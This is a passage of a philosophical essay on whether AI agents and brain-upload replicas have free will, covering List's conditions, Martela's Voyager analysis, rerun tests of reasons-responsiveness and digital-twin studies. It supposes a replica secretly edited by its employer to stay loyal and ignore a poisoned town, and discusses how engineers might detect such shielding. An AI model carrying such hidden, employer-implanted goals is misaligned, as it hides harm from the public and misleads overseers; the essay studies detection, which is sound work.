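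To find out whether a system meets them, we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way. This adapts an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires is, by definition, an agent. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on how observers see things. He treats the success of such an explanation only as evidence that the system is an agent, and compares it to his driving licence, which is evidence that he can drive but doesn't constitute his ability.

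The second condition concerns possibilities at the level of agents, so a deterministic program can meet it. For the third, List asks whether the agent would not have acted as it did without a particular mental state, and whether it would have acted that way again with the same state in other similar circumstances. His intention to vote yes in a committee meets both parts, since he wouldn't have raised his arm without it and would raise it again in a similar vote. The overridden replica's intention to write to the regulator fails the second part, because on five occasions the replica has the intention and doesn't write.

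List holds that a system has free will only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well as saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to switch on the heating. List says the same of a chess computer. His test is stricter than McCarthy's account, on which a chess program that compares its moves has a minimal free will.

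Ines's faithful replica should pass. Its employer can calculate every step of the emulation, but nobody could learn from a list of billions of firings why the replica wrote to the regulator rather than to a newspaper. To explain that, they would have to mention what it remembers, what it wants and what it expects a regulator to do.

The converted replica should pass List's test too. It could speak, it wants to protect the company, and what it does depends on that desire. But his conditions don't cover how an agent came by its goals, so passing would show at most that the replica has free will in his sense, not that its goals are its own.

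### Voyager and Spitenik

The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to language-model agents in an article in *AI and Ethics* (2025). One of his examples is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a video game about exploring a world and making things from what is found there. *Voyager* (2023) describes a system that sets its own sequence of tasks, stores the skills it learns in a library, and uses feedback from the game and its own errors to check and improve its attempts. Its overall goal, according to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), is to discover as many different things as possible. Martela's other example, Spitenik, is an assassin drone that he made up.

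The abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, claims that the only viable way to explain either system is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Martela concludes that both have "functional" free will. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical" free will, meaning intentions that alter physical chains of causes. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he considers the result broadly applicable to current language-model agents.

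List is more cautious, and says he wants to set out the criteria, not to settle whether any current system meets them. He also rejects the split between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound inferior. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents.

Suppose Voyager starts digging for iron. A natural explanation is that it wants to find new things and expects iron tools to help, and tracing the arithmetic inside the language model would not yield one as helpful. The software around the model offers an intermediate explanation. It repeatedly prompts the model for a new task, runs its answer and reports any errors. This loop explains, without reference to wants, why Voyager never stops setting itself tasks, but not why it chose iron over wool. So Martela seems right about Voyager's choice of iron but wrong about its constant task-setting.

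Spitenik adds less because Martela invented both the drone and its behavior. He gives it abilities like those of present drones, so it can illustrate how the test works, but only a study of a real drone could show that one passes.

Voyager also has a fixed goal that its makers gave it. It can choose between iron and wool, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that it could decide that discovery is pointless and pursue something else. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro would say that it only chooses among lower goals to serve a higher one. Ines's replica can come to doubt the convictions it started with, so it could meet List's conditions and the further condition of being able to reconsider its highest goal.

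### When the best explanation misleads

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology object that List's three conditions establish only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. They argue that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. They also argue that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, and that no current AI system has them.

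List's third condition requires an agent's beliefs and goals to make a difference to what it does, so the objection is wrong that he treats them as convenient summaries that don't cause anything. Another part of the objection is that developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. This is a serious worry about companies, but it isn't evidence about whether the system has free will. A firm can be liable for what its employees freely do, and List says that free will isn't enough for moral responsibility.

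A good explanation of what something does can still leave open what it is. If someone plays a recording of Ines saying why she went to the regulator, the best explanation of the words refers to her beliefs and desires, but the loudspeaker has neither. List can answer that the beliefs in this explanation are Ines's, and that the loudspeaker doesn't respond to anything new.

A harder case is an enormous table of answers that engineers compile by questioning a million copies of Ines. The table gives her answer to any question on its list, however surprising, and someone who didn't know how it worked would explain its answers by attributing reasons to it. On Dennett's definition, taken literally, it would still be an agent after someone opened the box and found the table. List treats that explanation only as evidence of agency, so he can change his mind when he sees the table. Anyone using his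 test should therefore look inside the system when they can, even if an explanation by reasons fits its behaviour.

### Rerunning a decision with different reasons

Engineers can also test a replica's reasons-responsiveness by rerunning it from a saved state and changing what the papers say from one set of runs to the next. Researchers can't do this with Ines. Once she has read that the leak is under repair, they can't return her to her earlier state to see what she would have done if she had read something else. They can give different versions to different people, but they would learn only how people respond on average, not how she would.

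The changes should include some that matter to the decision and some that don't. The table compares a faithful replica with a crude program that writes to the regulator whenever it finds the word "poison". The engineers run each version 1,000 times, with fresh random bits for the replica, and count the letters. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the papers describe | Letters from the replica | Letters from the word-matching program |
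|---|---|---|
| A small leak, which the company is repairing | 700 | 0 |
| The same leak and repair, in a town with another name | 690 | 0 |
| The same leak, which nobody is repairing | 930 | 0 |
| The same leak and repair, when the regulator already knows | 40 | 0 |
| Poisoned water, in those words | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned water, described only by the chemicals and the illnesses | 1,000 | 0 |
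| Rat poison in the canteen cupboard | 0 | 1,000 |

A simple measure of how much a reason affects the replica is

effect of the reason = share of runs with a letter when the reason is present − share when it is absent

Learning that nobody is repairing the leak raises the share of runs from 0.70 to 0.93. Renaming the town changes it by only 0.01, which could easily be chance, since two sets of 1,000 runs with identical papers could differ by 0.04. The program seems to care about poisoned towns only until someone rewords the papers. If the replica used no random bits, each version would give a single answer, but engineers could still gradually raise the number of sick people and find the number at which it spoke up.

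Engineers could run Fischer's test of reasons-responsiveness on a replica, whereas for a human being it is a thought experiment. If the replica responded well to many reasons, each worded in many ways, that would be strong evidence of the control that Fischer and Ravizza describe. The test could also reveal a thought block, since a replica with one would write no letters in any version of the test.

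With more work, the engineers could look for the shielding that keeps the converted replica loyal. They could have a visitor mention the faulty boiler and the guest in hospital before the replica reads the papers. If the replica remembers the guest, but the reminder never affects its decision in 1,000 runs, however the visitor words it, something may be keeping the memory from affecting its loyalty. That would be a reason to search the program but not proof, because Morag might be equally unmoved by Ines's story even though nobody has shielded her.

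These counts wouldn't persuade an agent-causal libertarian, or a supporter of integrated information theory who wants to examine the hardware. They also don't show where the replica's values came from. If it writes fewer letters than it did last year, it may have changed its mind, or the employer may have edited it. The engineers would need a record of changes to the program to know which.

Testing also raises a moral problem if the replica is sentient, because each run is then an experience. Testing the seven versions in the table would mean running a sentient being through a decision 7,000 times, with most runs ending once the engineers had their answer.

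In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave moral dilemmas to a language model set to always produce the same output for the same prompt, then added new circumstances such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter would have counted unchanging judgments as evidence against the idea that a deterministic system can have compatibilist free will. The model adjusted its choices in response to the new information, and Porter took this as a sign of free will in a functional sense.

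The experiment shows that a fixed program can give different verdicts in different circumstances. But Porter counts a judgment that shifts under social pressure as a response to reasons, when often it is a failure to respond to them. If Ines decided that a leak was harmless because her colleagues kept insisting it was, we would think less of her judgment. Anyone designing a test of reasons-responsiveness has to specify beforehand which changes should make a difference, and reward the agent for ignoring the others. Porter also describes the model as feeling discomfort at its own inconsistencies, but the words it produces can't establish that it does.

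### What fidelity tests would check

If Ines makes choices, one might hope to show that her replica does too by showing that it is a good enough copy. Linssen and Koene propose two kinds of tests of how good a copy is. The first measures how often the model's neurons fire, how the gaps between signals vary, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second tests the person, with tasks such as remembering which letter appeared several steps earlier in a series, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, planning a sequence of moves, retelling a story, and recalling private memories. An expert would also take tests in her own field.

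The replica should match the original person rather than score highly on the tests, so if Ines had dyslexia, the replica ought to have it too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the scan, because becoming an upload could change someone's personality and wishes.

Of the listed tests, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test may be the most relevant to autonomy. The person sorts cards by a rule she must work out from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning, and the examiner sees how quickly she adapts, which shows whether she can give up a strategy that has stopped working. But a replica could switch from sorting by colour to sorting by shape and still be unable to think of telling a regulator anything.

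The thought-blocked replica might pass nearly every test, because its memory, language and ability to plan are mostly Ines's, and standard tests are unlikely to cover what she would do about a poisoned town. Someone who suspected an edit would have to test the replica on the subjects where the employer had a motive to make one.

Fidelity tests could also catch behavior that depends on the software's settings. Engineers choose the length of the simulation's time steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too long can make model neurons fire together when real ones wouldn't. They think it would be easy to compare versions of the model that differ in such settings. If, over many runs, the replica wrote to the regulator with one step length but kept quiet with a slightly shorter one, its makers could hardly say they had learned what Ines would do.

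Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for fidelity. Researchers have no agreed set of tests and can't in general read the meaning of neural signals. The tests are further limited as a measure of autonomy because they compare the replica with its original. A perfect replica of someone with an overwhelming compulsion would have the compulsion too. A high score would support the claim that if Ines's freedom lies in the way her brain works, her replica has it as well.

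### Language models that imitate particular people

Researchers already make programs that answer questions as a particular person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then used the transcripts to have a language model answer questions from a long-running American opinion survey as each person. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only about 81% of the time. The study's main result is the ratio of these two figures, which means the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves.

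Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues, compared people with "digital twins", models given extensive information about them, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

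Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model chooses. If the model is playing Ines and its answer is that it would report the poisoned water to the regulator, that answer is a prediction of what Ines would do, given in her voice. A minute later the same model could play her manager and generate a promise to shred the papers. It has no more stake in the first answer than in the second. An actor could also play both, but he has his own convictions outside the role, and an accuracy score doesn't show that the model has any.

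A model with high average accuracy can also be wrong about the decision that matters. It might predict 99 of Ines's opinions correctly but fail to predict that she would expose her employer, because nothing in her interview pointed to it. And a mismatch with the original person doesn't show that a replica is an automaton. After ten years of thinking for itself, Ines's replica reported a second poisoned town when she would not have. If replicas were scored on agreement with the original, hers would lose points for this decision, even though it is one of the clearest signs of the replica's autonomy.

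### When people credit robots with free will

Psychologists and philosophers have also studied what leads people to say that a machine is free. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2015), Joshua Shepherd asked people about conscious and non-conscious agents that behaved identically, and found that people treated consciousness as crucial to free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, which criticizes List, summarizes the result as people crediting robots with free will only if they presume the robots are conscious.

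In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2019), Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall studied which aspects of consciousness matter to people when they judge whether something has free will. They gave people descriptions of humanoid robots and asked about the robots' sensations, emotions, reasoning and free will. Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret proved important. People seem to credit a conscious robot with free will partly because they think it can feel such emotions about what it has done.

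These results suggest that the public would probably consider Ines's sentient replica free, since it has been ashamed of the boiler from its first moment. But the experiments measure what people believe about a description. If the employer announced that its replicas feel nothing, many people would presumably stop thinking of them as free, even though the replicas hadn't changed. Participants could also learn from the story which robots were conscious, but nobody in the archive will have that information.

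The findings have some bearing on List's account, which aims to capture the ordinary understanding of free will and holds that a system could have free will without experiencing anything. If most people think otherwise, his definition departs from ordinary usage on this point. He might reply that people have only met free agents that were also conscious, so they have had no need to separate the two. Surveys can't show whether List or the majority is right.

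### Can an algorithm decide who is free?

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro argue that no algorithm is free. They also claim that freedom is not a computable property, so no algorithm could always tell free beings from unfree ones. A broader version of this claim is that nobody can test for free will at all.

The claim fits oddly with their other conclusion, that nothing that runs as a program is free. If that conclusion is right, we could judge Ines's replica just by checking whether it runs as a program. On their view, the difficult cases would be beings whose inner workings, unlike the replica's, are unknown.

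Computer science has a similar-sounding result that doesn't depend on their definition of freedom. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s, is about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property. Giving a different verdict when there is a good enough reason to looks like such a property, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it responds to reasons.

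The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular program, just as mathematicians can often prove that a given program will eventually stop. A replica on a machine with a fixed amount of memory also has a finite number of possible states, which a checker could go through in principle, although in practice there would be far too many. The theorem also applies only to a program's results, not to how it reaches them, so it doesn't stop anyone from reading the code of McCarthy's two noughts-and-crosses programs and seeing which one compares its moves.

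A procedure can provide evidence even if it sometimes fails. Doctors have no infallible way to tell whether a patient's judgment is sound enough to refuse an operation. They ask what she understands, see whether new facts affect her decision, and look for signs that someone is pressuring her. Engineers could do all of this with the replica, and also rerun its decisions and search its program for edits. They might still be wrong, particularly about a clever edit, but the question would be open to evidence.

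But if freedom requires something that neither brain processes nor chance can explain, as Génova and Quintanilla Navarro's definition seems to imply, then no rerun, scan or conversation could reveal it. In that case, the broader claim that nobody can test for free will may be true. But no test could show that Ines is free either, so people who call her free anyway can't count the lack of a test against her replica.
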